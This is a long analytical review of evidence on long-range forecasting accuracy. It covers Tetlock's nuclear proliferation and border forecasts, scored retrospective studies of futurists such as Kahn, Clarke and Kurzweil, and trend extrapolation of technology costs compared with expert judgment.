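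Tetlock and colleagues compared simple averaging with the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator, which starts from the base rate and uses how far forecasters moved away from it to estimate how much separate information they hold. The aggregator did best at five and ten years, while simple averaging was slightly better at twenty-five. The researchers suggest that people may have useful specialised knowledge about the next ten years, whereas their differences at twenty-five years are mostly random error, which a simple average removes. However, the aggregator's results benefited somewhat from hindsight, because they supplied it with the base rates that later proved correct.

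Averaging did not make border experts more useful. A group of non-experts did slightly better on borders than a group of experts.

### Did the forecasts fit together?

A person's forecasts for different horizons should be consistent. If the risk is constant, the ten- and twenty-five-year forecasts can be calculated from the five-year forecast with the compounding formula. Tetlock and colleagues compared this formula with a cruder rule that adds up the risk for each five-year period, up to a maximum of 100%.

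Suppose someone gives probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% for five, ten and twenty-five years. Compounding the 20% gives 36% and 67% for the two later horizons, an average of 13.5 points away from this person's answers. Adding gives 40% and 100%, an average of 15 points away. Across all the forecasts, the average difference was 8 points for compounding and 10 for adding. People gave higher probabilities for longer horizons, with an average increase of 4 points from five years to ten and another 8 from ten to twenty-five. But most of those who started at 10% or more did not raise their probabilities as much as compounding requires.

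The probability scale allowed only multiples of 10%, which makes this test hard to interpret. A perfectly consistent person who sees a 4% chance of an event over five years would see an 8% chance over ten and 18% over twenty-five, but these round to 0%, 10% and 20%. A researcher who starts from the rounded 0% will expect 0% at every horizon and conclude that this person is off by 15 points on average. Tetlock and colleagues now recommend asking for dates, which avoids the problem. Forecasters first say whether an event will ever happen, then give the year by which it is 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened.

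The paper claims that the proliferation experts were more consistent as well as more accurate, and treats their consistency as evidence against luck. The evidence that they were more consistent is thin. Among people who started at 10% or more, the experts' forecasts were closest to the formula, but in the analysis of all forecasts expertise made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.31). Real risks can also rise or fall over time, and a good forecaster should then depart from the formula.

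### Fifty and a hundred years

To see how far the forecasters' skill might reach, Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores at five, ten and twenty-five years and extended it:

Brier score at t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

Here α is the number of years at which the score reaches 0.5, and β controls how steeply it rises. The curve starts at zero, on the assumption that people know the present state of the world, and can rise to 1. On proliferation, both groups would still do better than a 50% guess, which scores 0.25, after a hundred years, and experts would do much better than the other group. On borders, both groups would reach 0.25 just after fifty years.

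These dates depend heavily on which scores the curve is drawn through. A curve of this type through the rounded border scores at ten and twenty-five years reaches 0.25 at about fifty years, but one through the scores at five and twenty-five years reaches it at about sixty-eight. Nobody can check the projection either, because the forecasters gave no probabilities for proliferation or borders beyond twenty-five years.

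In 1997 they did look further ahead on one subject, the use of nuclear weapons in combat:

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The two groups' forecasts of nuclear war agree by fifty years, so the experts' better record on proliferation does not help choose between them at that range. The average forecasts also grow at different rates. The experts' average rises from 11% over twenty-five years to 40% over a hundred, close to the 37% that a constant risk would give. The other forecasters' average rises from 18% to 42%, well below the 55% that a constant risk would give. Some of that shortfall is not an error, because an average of differing risks grows more slowly than a single constant risk.

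Opinions about deterrence predicted these answers much better than expertise did. People who thought deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear war within a century than people who thought it robust (a correlation of 0.77). But views on deterrence were unrelated to forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

### How much the record can support

The proliferation result depends on only three changes, the last of them in 2006. After the 1997 forecasts, only Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, and both did so within ten years. The last fifteen years of the twenty-five-year forecasts therefore tested only whether forecasters were right to expect that Iran, Iraq, Libya and the others would *not* acquire them. Predicting this correctly takes some skill, but it is not the same as foreseeing a change two decades away.

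Only one country, North Korea, acquired nuclear weapons more than ten years after a forecast. It did so eighteen years after the 1988 round, in which four experts took part. Borders are a better test of long-range foresight because four changes happened more than ten years after the forecasts. The forecasters showed much less skill in predicting border changes.

A percentage can be based on very few events. In their reply to the commentaries, Tetlock and colleagues write that a government that acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But Pakistan was the only country to acquire weapons within five years of a forecast, and only in the 1997 round. The 82% means that nine of the eleven experts gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

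The paper puts the experts' lead over non-experts at 0.40 standard deviations. It counts overlapping forecasts as 126 separate observations, and on that count chance would produce such a lead less than once in a thousand tries. Chance would produce the same lead about once in eighty tries with 42 independent questions, and about once in fifteen with one observation for each of the 23 countries and groups. The experts' lead over the base-rate rule was smaller, at 0.22 standard deviations, and with 42 observations chance would produce it about once in six tries. The paper corrects for unequal variances but not for the overlap between forecasts.

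Sceptics also complain that Tetlock chose subjects on which forecasters had a good chance of succeeding. He and his co-authors accept this. They wanted to find out whether long-range skill exists anywhere, and a favourable choice of subject is legitimate for that purpose. But readers cannot assume the scores are typical of political questions in general. The wider project also collected twenty-five-year forecasts of disasters and carbon dioxide emissions, which the 2023 paper does not cover.

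Another objection is that the period was unusually quiet. To test this, Tetlock and his co-authors asked colleagues which events of those years could easily have gone differently. Only a nuclear-armed Iran seemed at least moderately plausible to them. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired weapons slightly increased the experts' lead, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had rated this as more likely than the generalists had. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, everyone's scores would have been far worse and the lead would have shrunk to 0.36. The researchers are less confident in their later reply, where they write that a chain reaction across the Arab world and beyond would quickly have erased the lead. In the border forecasts, a successful secession by Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan would have made little difference to the comparison.

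These checks address the objection that the result depended on one lucky outcome. They can't show how well experts would forecast in a period when different causes were at work, because the researchers changed only the outcomes, not the forecasts. People who had lived through a more violent 1980s might have made different forecasts.

### Why expertise helped on one subject only

Two of the commentators offer explanations for the gap between the proliferation and border forecasts. According to Tetlock and colleagues' summary, Treisman argues in *What is predictable?* (2024) that expertise helps when causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Building a bomb requires certain materials, skills and political decisions, and specialists can check which countries meet these requirements. Borders change for reasons that differ from place to place, so a person who understands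 Sudan's civil war may know nothing useful about the dispute between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and few specialists can know all forty cases.

Treisman adds that some things are easier to predict in the long run than in the short run, such as the effect of economic development on democracy. A growing economy may make a country more likely to become democratic eventually but be of little help in predicting when.

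Poast offers a more practical explanation. Someone who follows Iran's nuclear programme in the news will miss technical obstacles that a specialist would notice, and so tends to overestimate how easily a country can build a weapon. That fits the non-experts' higher rate of false alarms. Border disputes require less technical knowledge, so a generalist can judge them about as well as a specialist.

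Tetlock and colleagues largely reject another possible reason, the rushed conditions, because having to work quickly should have handicapped both groups. They find it more plausible that the science behind nuclear weapons is better developed than the science of secession. Like Treisman, they proposed their explanation after seeing the results. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict other subjects on which experts will beat generalists.

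Poast also questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score. He argues that a good theory makes conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to violence and instability, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the western and central European powers did not go back to war with each other. Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate.

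Crediting Mearsheimer's forecast of what would happen without NATO seems too generous, because NATO survived and nobody can tell whether he was right. Conditional forecasts like his are often more useful than unconditional ones, as Tetlock and colleagues agree. A government would rather know how sanctions change Iran's chances of building a bomb than know the chances alone. But conditional forecasts make long-range records even harder to build. If each condition has a one-in-five chance of being met, researchers need about 500 questions to get 100 they can score.

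## Old predictions about technology and society, scored in hindsight

Tetlock worded his questions so that someone could score the answers later. Most people who have predicted the world decades ahead did so in books, essays and interviews, without probabilities and often without dates. Several reviewers have counted how many of these predictions came true. Their results for long-range predictions range from 14% to 89%, and much of that range comes from differences in how they scored.

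### How reviewers score an old prediction

A reviewer has to use discretion in choosing whose predictions to collect, picking them out of the text, deciding what each one meant and judging whether it came true. Kott and Perconti (2018) describe these choices in unusual detail in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, their study of how well people in the 1990s had foreseen the military technology of 2020. Both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, Kott as chief scientist and Perconti as director.

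The researchers searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 about warfare in 2020 and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an army study group, and an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer. They rejected others that were too vague or did not name the year. They took 81 statements from the five sources, leaving out any that were too vague to judge, required secret information, or concerned nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

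They also reworded the statements. Where a source had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they changed this to say that it would be. That makes scoring easier, but it turns a cautious forecast into a firm one. O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainties at length, but none of that discussion counted in the scoring.

A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested and qualified a complete working system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. It counted even if no army had bought the system in quantity. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts. Each scored only the statements in fields they knew, and could give partial credit. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of averaging the scores, and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

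One forecast was that a "combat air platform" would use a tilt-rotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. Six of the seven judges whose scores the paper prints gave this half credit, and the seventh gave none. Yet US marines have taken an American tilt-rotor, the Osprey, to war. The judges presumably withheld full credit because the Osprey mainly carries troops. A more generous judge could have called the forecast entirely true, but it would then also have been an easy one, because the Osprey first flew in 1989, before any of the five sources appeared.

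The average score over all 81 statements was 0.76. If every statement with at least half credit counts as correct, 81% were correct. Kott and Perconti's third measure counts a forecast as correct if research in that direction had advanced significantly and was still active. This gives 89%, but a forecast of a weapon that nobody has built can count as correct as long as laboratories are still working on it, so the first two figures are better evidence of foresight.

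Contradictory forecasts also raise the score. Peters expected that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. They disagreed in the same way about lasers. When a collection includes both a forecast and its denial, one of the two will usually come true whatever happens.

### *The Year 2000*

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of professional futurism. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, and then co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The book lists 100 technical innovations that the two men considered very likely by the end of the century.

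In 2002 Richard Albright published an assessment of that list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts rated each forecast as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

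The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation for days and for months, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap, reasonably effective defences against ballistic missiles.

Albright's scale mixes up whether a forecast came true with how remarkable it was, which can produce odd results. If seven experts rate a forecast "Okay" and one rates it "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight experts think it came true. If four experts say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is 2 and the forecast passes. The experts also differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as the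 satellite broadcasts, and least about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

Whether 45% is a good result depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each item had "a great likelihood" of happening by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two interpretations. In the harsher one, they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. In the milder one, they thought 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a "great likelihood" of happening, which might mean a probability anywhere from 65% to 90%.

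He prefers the harsher interpretation because the same book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the 100 items must have had a probability above 83%.

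Kahn and Wiener appear overconfident on both interpretations. On the milder one, they should have expected at least 59 of the items to come true (65% of 90), but only about 45 did. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. At 75% for every item, it would have been 0.34. Albright's strict cut-off may explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it on the harsher interpretation.

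The 45% has no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 items. Kahn and Wiener denied that the book was an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, and wrote that uncertainties beyond five or ten years were usually very large. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a list of 100 things they thought very likely to happen within 33 years.

### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

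Fye and colleagues (2013) looked at technology forecasts that named a year. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did. Fye and colleagues excluded horizons of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% describes forecasts of roughly eleven to twenty years.

A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2010 was successful if it arrived within six years of 2010, between 2004 and 2016. A five-year forecast had a margin of only a year and a half on either side. Long-range forecasts did worse even though they were allowed larger errors in years.

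This rule is much stricter than Kott and Perconti's, because it also counts a forecast as false if the technology arrives too early. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a new kind of sensor for 2020, and a company started selling it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score that forecast as entirely true, but under Fye's rule it would be false, since the window runs from about 2013 to 2027. Kott and Perconti call their result "far higher" than Fye's, but their figure measures how often a technology existed by the forecast date, while Fye's measures how often the forecaster got the date roughly right.

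Muehlhauser thought Fye and colleagues' methods were transparent enough to build on. Open Philanthropy commissioned the same researchers to do a follow-up focused on long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited how far they could adjust the method to suit the results, although they used a slightly different set of source documents than planned. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge reliably, such as one from 1964 that expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000. Both studies compared the forecasts with a model of random guessing, which Muehlhauser did not find convincing.

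A smaller study can be compared with chance. In 1981 researchers drew up 18 scenarios for mental health care using the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others think. They predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in twenty. This is modest evidence of skill, and it would be weaker if an ordinary nurse in 1981 could have done just as well.

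Kott and Perconti also cite TechCast, a forecasting project that asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. In its own validation studies, the typical error for ten-year forecasts was between one year early and three years late. That sounds far better than Fye's result, but the figure is reliable only if the studies accounted for technologies that still have not reached 30%. Leaving them out would remove the biggest errors.

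### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) tested the claim that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. This was a common reply to the argument by Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He asked a small research company, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He wanted to avoid picking people who were famous for being right. These three owed their fame to their stories, so Arb used only their non-fiction.

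Arb's researchers gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. Contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of an error they found. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. A prediction that something would happen eventually could therefore be scored against a deadline its author had never set.

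Karnofsky looked at predictions with horizons of thirty years or more. He calculated hit rates after leaving out the ambiguous cases and near misses. The last two columns of this table show what happens if they all count as wrong or all count as right:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | If the unclear cases are wrong | If they are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
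| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to see callers and to read documents and passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considered Clarke solid but harder to judge, because many of his predictions were about details of rocketry and many of his correct ones amounted to saying that progress would not be very exciting. Heinlein did badly. He correctly predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere he predicted that medicine would conquer it.

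Overall, Karnofsky thinks the three men did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people trying something difficult without much effort. He argues that modern AI forecasters have put in far more work, so their forecasts deserve at least as much attention.

The scoring was generous in places. Arb marked as right a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. It also marked as right a writer's prediction that the consequences of waste and pollution would become more apparent with time. A strict reader would exclude the first because it is not a prediction and the second because it was almost certain to come true.

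The choice of forecasters affects the results as much as the scoring does. A reviewer who started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists would probably be less optimistic than Karnofsky. The list included Alvin Toffler, who in 1970 expected people to colonise the oceans long before 2000; the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who in 1981 expected many space colonies by about 2010; and Patrick Dixon, who in 1998 reasoned from falling prices that homes would have a large number of phone lines by 2005. Starting from impressive documents creates the opposite bias. Bill Gates's 1995 memo on the importance of the internet looks prescient, but people still read it partly because he turned out to be right.

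### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made enough predictions about 2009 and 2019 for others to grade his accuracy at both ten and twenty years. He believed that technology improves exponentially, and that this trend began with biological evolution and continues through computers to future AI.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Nine people took part, and one graded every statement. Of all their grades, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through another website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%.

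Both groups of volunteers graded the same book, so the twelve-point gap between them comes from the judges and from which statements they chose to grade. Kurzweil also divided the text differently for his count. He wrote, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives one hit out of two. A reviewer who treated the sentence as a single prediction would record a miss.

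A reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* gives another reason why forecasters score themselves higher than strangers do. When strangers misunderstand a prediction, the claim they score instead is usually false, because most specific claims about the future are false. The forecaster remembers what he meant and can choose the interpretation that came true.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. The results were much worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers called 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on 10%. One failed prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

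The 12% is the share of all grades that were "true", and it overstates how many of his predictions came true. If one averages the grades for each statement, only three of the 105 are closer to "true" than to any other grade. The statement with the best average was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which required no exponential progress. Armstrong defends it by arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. He had also told the volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, and gave "people will breathe oxygen" as an example of one that should count as true.

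Some readers think Kurzweil was mostly right but about ten years too early. An error of that size might not matter to a venture capitalist, but it would matter to someone who planned a factory around his dates. Under Fye's rule, a ten-year prediction counts as correct only if it is off by three years or less.

### One prediction, read strictly and leniently

In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth, even without knowing the friends' location. He added that "perhaps only fifty years from now" a person would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali "just as well" as from London. Karnofsky lists this as a correct prediction about the year 2000.

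| Part of the prediction | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2014, fifty years after he spoke | 2000, the year in Karnofsky's list |
| Contact with friends anywhere | True: by 2014 mobile phones and email reached most people | False: in 2000 most people had no mobile phone |
| Satellites make it possible | True: satellites carry some calls | False: undersea cables carry nearly all traffic between continents |
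| Business from Tahiti | True: someone there can join a business call | False: few London bankers could move there without their work suffering |

The prediction is entirely right on a lenient reading and entirely wrong on a strict one. Karnofsky reads the last part leniently, assuming that Clarke meant something like a business call. The strict reading seems too harsh, because Clarke's main idea was that distance would stop mattering for communication, and it largely has. But the part about satellites matters too, because an investor who followed it would have bought satellites when cables were the better investment.

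The scorers also disagreed about how difficult this prediction was. Arb first rated it as difficult, then lowered the rating to the middle of the scale. Karnofsky thinks the first rating was right.

Together, decisions like these can change a hit rate considerably. Arb marked 277 of Clarke's predictions as clearly right or clearly wrong. A stricter reader who changed 28 of them, a tenth of the total, from right to wrong would lower his hit rate from 47% to 36%, and a more lenient reader who changed 28 from wrong to right would raise it to 57%.

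### What a hit rate can show

A hit rate can reveal overconfidence when forecasters claimed to be nearly sure, as Kahn and Wiener did. Asimov and Clarke gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were well calibrated. Karnofsky separates calibration from whether people can make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right. He notes that hit rates of 40 to 50% recur and concludes that people can make such predictions, even if they often express too much confidence.

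The distinction is fair, but the second half of his conclusion depends on how surprising the hits were, and nobody in 1964 recorded how likely informed people thought the predictions were. If they would have given each of twenty predictions a 5% chance, we would expect about one hit by luck, and ten would be extraordinary. If they would have given each one a 50% chance, we would expect about ten.

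Arb tried to make up for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"). If the ratings worked, the difficult predictions should have failed much more often. For the three writers together, 40% of the clearly marked predictions rated 4 or 5 came true, compared with 45% of the rest. Asimov and Clarke even did better on the difficult ones, while Heinlein got only one of 17 right. Perhaps Asimov and Clarke had real insight that others lacked, but scorers who already know how things turned out may also find it easier to call a prediction prescient if it came true.

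Hit rates also leave out developments that the forecasters failed to predict, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. Suppose ten important weapons appear over twenty-five years. An analyst makes twenty forecasts, and fifteen come true, four about important weapons and eleven about lesser technologies. Her hit rate is 75%, but she missed six of the ten important weapons. An army can suffer more from failing to foresee an enemy's weapon than from wasting money on one that never works.

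### Field, horizon and method

Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies, because the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. Several of these comparisons suggest that accuracy depends on the subject of the prediction. In Albright's assessment, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons, armour and vehicles. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

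Kott and Perconti calculate that chance would produce such a gap less than once in 200 tries if half credit counts as a success, and about once in 29 if it does not. They treat the 81 statements as independent in both calculations, although several concern the same few technologies, such as drones and lasers. This overlap weakens the evidence, but Albright's similar result from a different period supports the finding.

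Albright suggests that the trends towards cheaper and more powerful computers were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend them. Kurzweil extended the same trends, but many of his predictions about computing still failed, including virtual touch and three-dimensional phone calls. Forecasters evidently cannot infer from falling computer prices which products people will want or which engineering problems will be hard to solve.

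In Arb's data, 51% of the three writers' clearly marked predictions about what technology would be able to do came true, compared with 35% of predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. All three writers did worse on the second kind, and Asimov had the largest gap, at 73% versus 32%.

Longer-range predictions mostly did worse. The success rate in Fye's study fell by more than half beyond ten years, and the share of favourable grades for Kurzweil's predictions fell from 42% at ten years to 24% at twenty. Kurzweil made both sets of predictions at the same time, using the same theory, which makes them easier to compare. But his predictions for 2019 were also much bolder than those for 2009, so distance may not explain the whole drop. The military forecasts scored far better than those in Fye's study, although they were for twenty to thirty years ahead, so comparing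 different studies would wrongly suggest that forecasts improve with distance.

These records are of little help in judging which methods work, because people who used different methods usually predicted different things. Kott and Perconti could have compared the novelist with the army study group, since they took 12 statements from one and 14 from the other. They chose not to, because a novelist writes mainly to entertain and because they had removed the doubts that more careful authors had expressed.

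## Projecting trends over decades, compared with expert judgment

*Trend extrapolation* means measuring how fast something has changed and assuming it will keep changing at the same average rate. This method is easier to test than the predictions in old books because anyone who applies the same rule to the same data gets the same forecast. Researchers can therefore run the rule on old data and compare its forecasts with what happened.

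### Extrapolating a falling cost, step by step

Suppose a product cost $100 ten years ago and costs $37 today. A forecaster who wants to know what it will cost in another ten years can work it out in four steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each year's cost. The cost of an improving technology often falls by a similar percentage each year, and logarithms turn equal percentages into equal steps. Here the logarithm has gone from 4.61 to 3.61.
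2. Find the average yearly change over the past m years. With m = 10, it is (3.61 − 4.61)/10 = −0.10, or a fall of nearly 10% a year. Only the first and last costs affect this average.
3. Add that change once for every year ahead. Ten years from now the logarithm will be 2.61, which means a cost of about $14.
4. Attach an error range. Let σ be the typical amount by which a single year's change differs from the average change. The variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is

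σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, σ²τ, comes from future shocks, which add up as in a random walk. The second, σ²τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated trend. An average of m yearly changes is typically off by σ/√m, and the forecaster repeats that error every year. After τ years it has grown to τσ/√m, and its square is the second term.

With σ = 0.1 and m = 10, the forecasts and their errors are:

| Years ahead | Forecast cost | Variance from shocks | Variance from the slope | Typical error (logarithm) | As a factor |
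|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 5 | $23 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 10 | $14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 20 | $5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.2 |

A typical error at ten years is a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, so the cost could easily be $9 or $21. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data. Beyond that, the error in the slope is larger. More data reduce only the slope error. If the forecaster had thirty years of past costs instead of ten, the typical error at ten years would shrink from a factor of 1.6 to 1.4.

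She also has to estimate σ from the same ten years, which widens the range further. Her 95% range for the cost in ten years should run from about $5 to $38. The top of that range is slightly above today's cost, so even after a decade of steady decline, she can't quite rule out that the cost will be no lower in ten years.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond derived and tested this formula in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They started with 66 series of past costs and kept the 53 in which the cost had clearly fallen. About three-quarters of these were chemicals and metals. The others included transistors, solar panels, black-and-white televisions and American milk. The average yearly fall ranged from about 1% for carbon black to 57% for DNA sequencing.

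For each series, they treated a past year as the present, used only the six previous years of data (m = 5), and forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead. This method, called *hindcasting*, produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to *autocorrelation*, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so the shocks cancel out less over time. Their predictions matched the errors well at nearly every horizon when they assumed that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. In the example above, this assumption raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 1.8 and hardly affects the one-year error.

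The match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% to fit the errors. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the individual series, it averaged only about 25%. Still, they adjusted only that one number to match the errors at twenty horizons.

The example is realistic, because in their data a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year typically has a σ of about 0.1. If costs behave as their model assumes, using ten years of such data to extrapolate ten years ahead would remove about 70% of the squared error of a "no change" forecast. For a technology whose cost falls by only 2% a year, it would remove only about 30%, because the noise is larger compared with the trend.

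This is much better evidence of long-range predictability than a hit rate from a book of predictions, but few of the series are long. Based on their published lengths, 26 of the 53 can test a ten-year forecast and only nine can test a twenty-year one. Milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 54 of the 121 twenty-year forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting each technology equally did not change the overall picture, but the twenty-year forecasts still cover only nine technologies.

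The selection of technologies also involved some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole cost series to decide whether its cost had fallen enough to include it. That could exclude technologies whose costs fell at first and then rose, which are the ones extrapolation predicts worst. Nuclear electricity was among the 13 they dropped, because its cost had risen.

The forecasts showed no sign of being consistently too high or too low up to eleven years ahead. Over longer periods, technologies improved slightly more slowly than the trend implied.

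They then forecast future solar panel prices. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and extending the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030. Their formula gives a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. The range is wide because it reflects what happened to other technologies, but most of it lies far below the 2013 price.

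### Experts and models on the cost of energy

Governments and companies often ask specialists instead. In an *expert elicitation*, researchers ask people who know a technology for a range of future costs with probabilities attached. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested such estimates against simple models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*.

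They took six energy technologies with both past elicitations and cost records. For each one, they gathered or generated forecasts from various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019. Some models extended a trend over time, as above. The others used *Wright's law*, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

The two kinds of model give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows at a steady rate. If it grows by 40% a year, it doubles about every two years, and a 20% fall in cost per doubling means costs fall by roughly 10% a year. The forecasts differ when growth speeds up or slows down. If growth in cumulative production dropped to 10% a year, Wright's law would give a yearly fall of only 3%, while someone extending the old trend would still expect 10%. The drawback of Wright's law is that the forecaster has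 to predict production as well.

The models did better than the experts on both of the study's measures. Their ranges included the actual 2019 costs more often, and their middle estimates were closer to those costs. But every method, including expert judgment, underestimated progress in almost every technology, so 2019 costs were mostly lower than predicted. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

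That explanation also limits what the result can show, because the six technologies share a period and many of the same causes, so they amount to far fewer than six independent tests. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, makes this point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The comparison might have gone differently in a decade when governments withdrew their support for clean energy. Such comparisons are also hard to make exact, because experts often give estimates for a particular kind of solar cell in a particular market, while a model uses whatever cost series exists.

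Experts are sometimes too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts made the opposite error with solar power, which improved faster than they expected. In both cases, their forecasts seem to have been too far from what the past record suggested.

Concern for their reputations may partly explain experts' errors about solar power, and this concern doesn't affect a model's projections. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that an expert who forecasts an 80% fall in cost in ten years risks being "laughed out of the room", even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast.

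Experts also tend to be too sure. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews often find actual values outside the experts' ranges. Overconfidence matters at least as much as the direction of the errors, because someone who knows a forecast is uncertain can prepare for more than one outcome.

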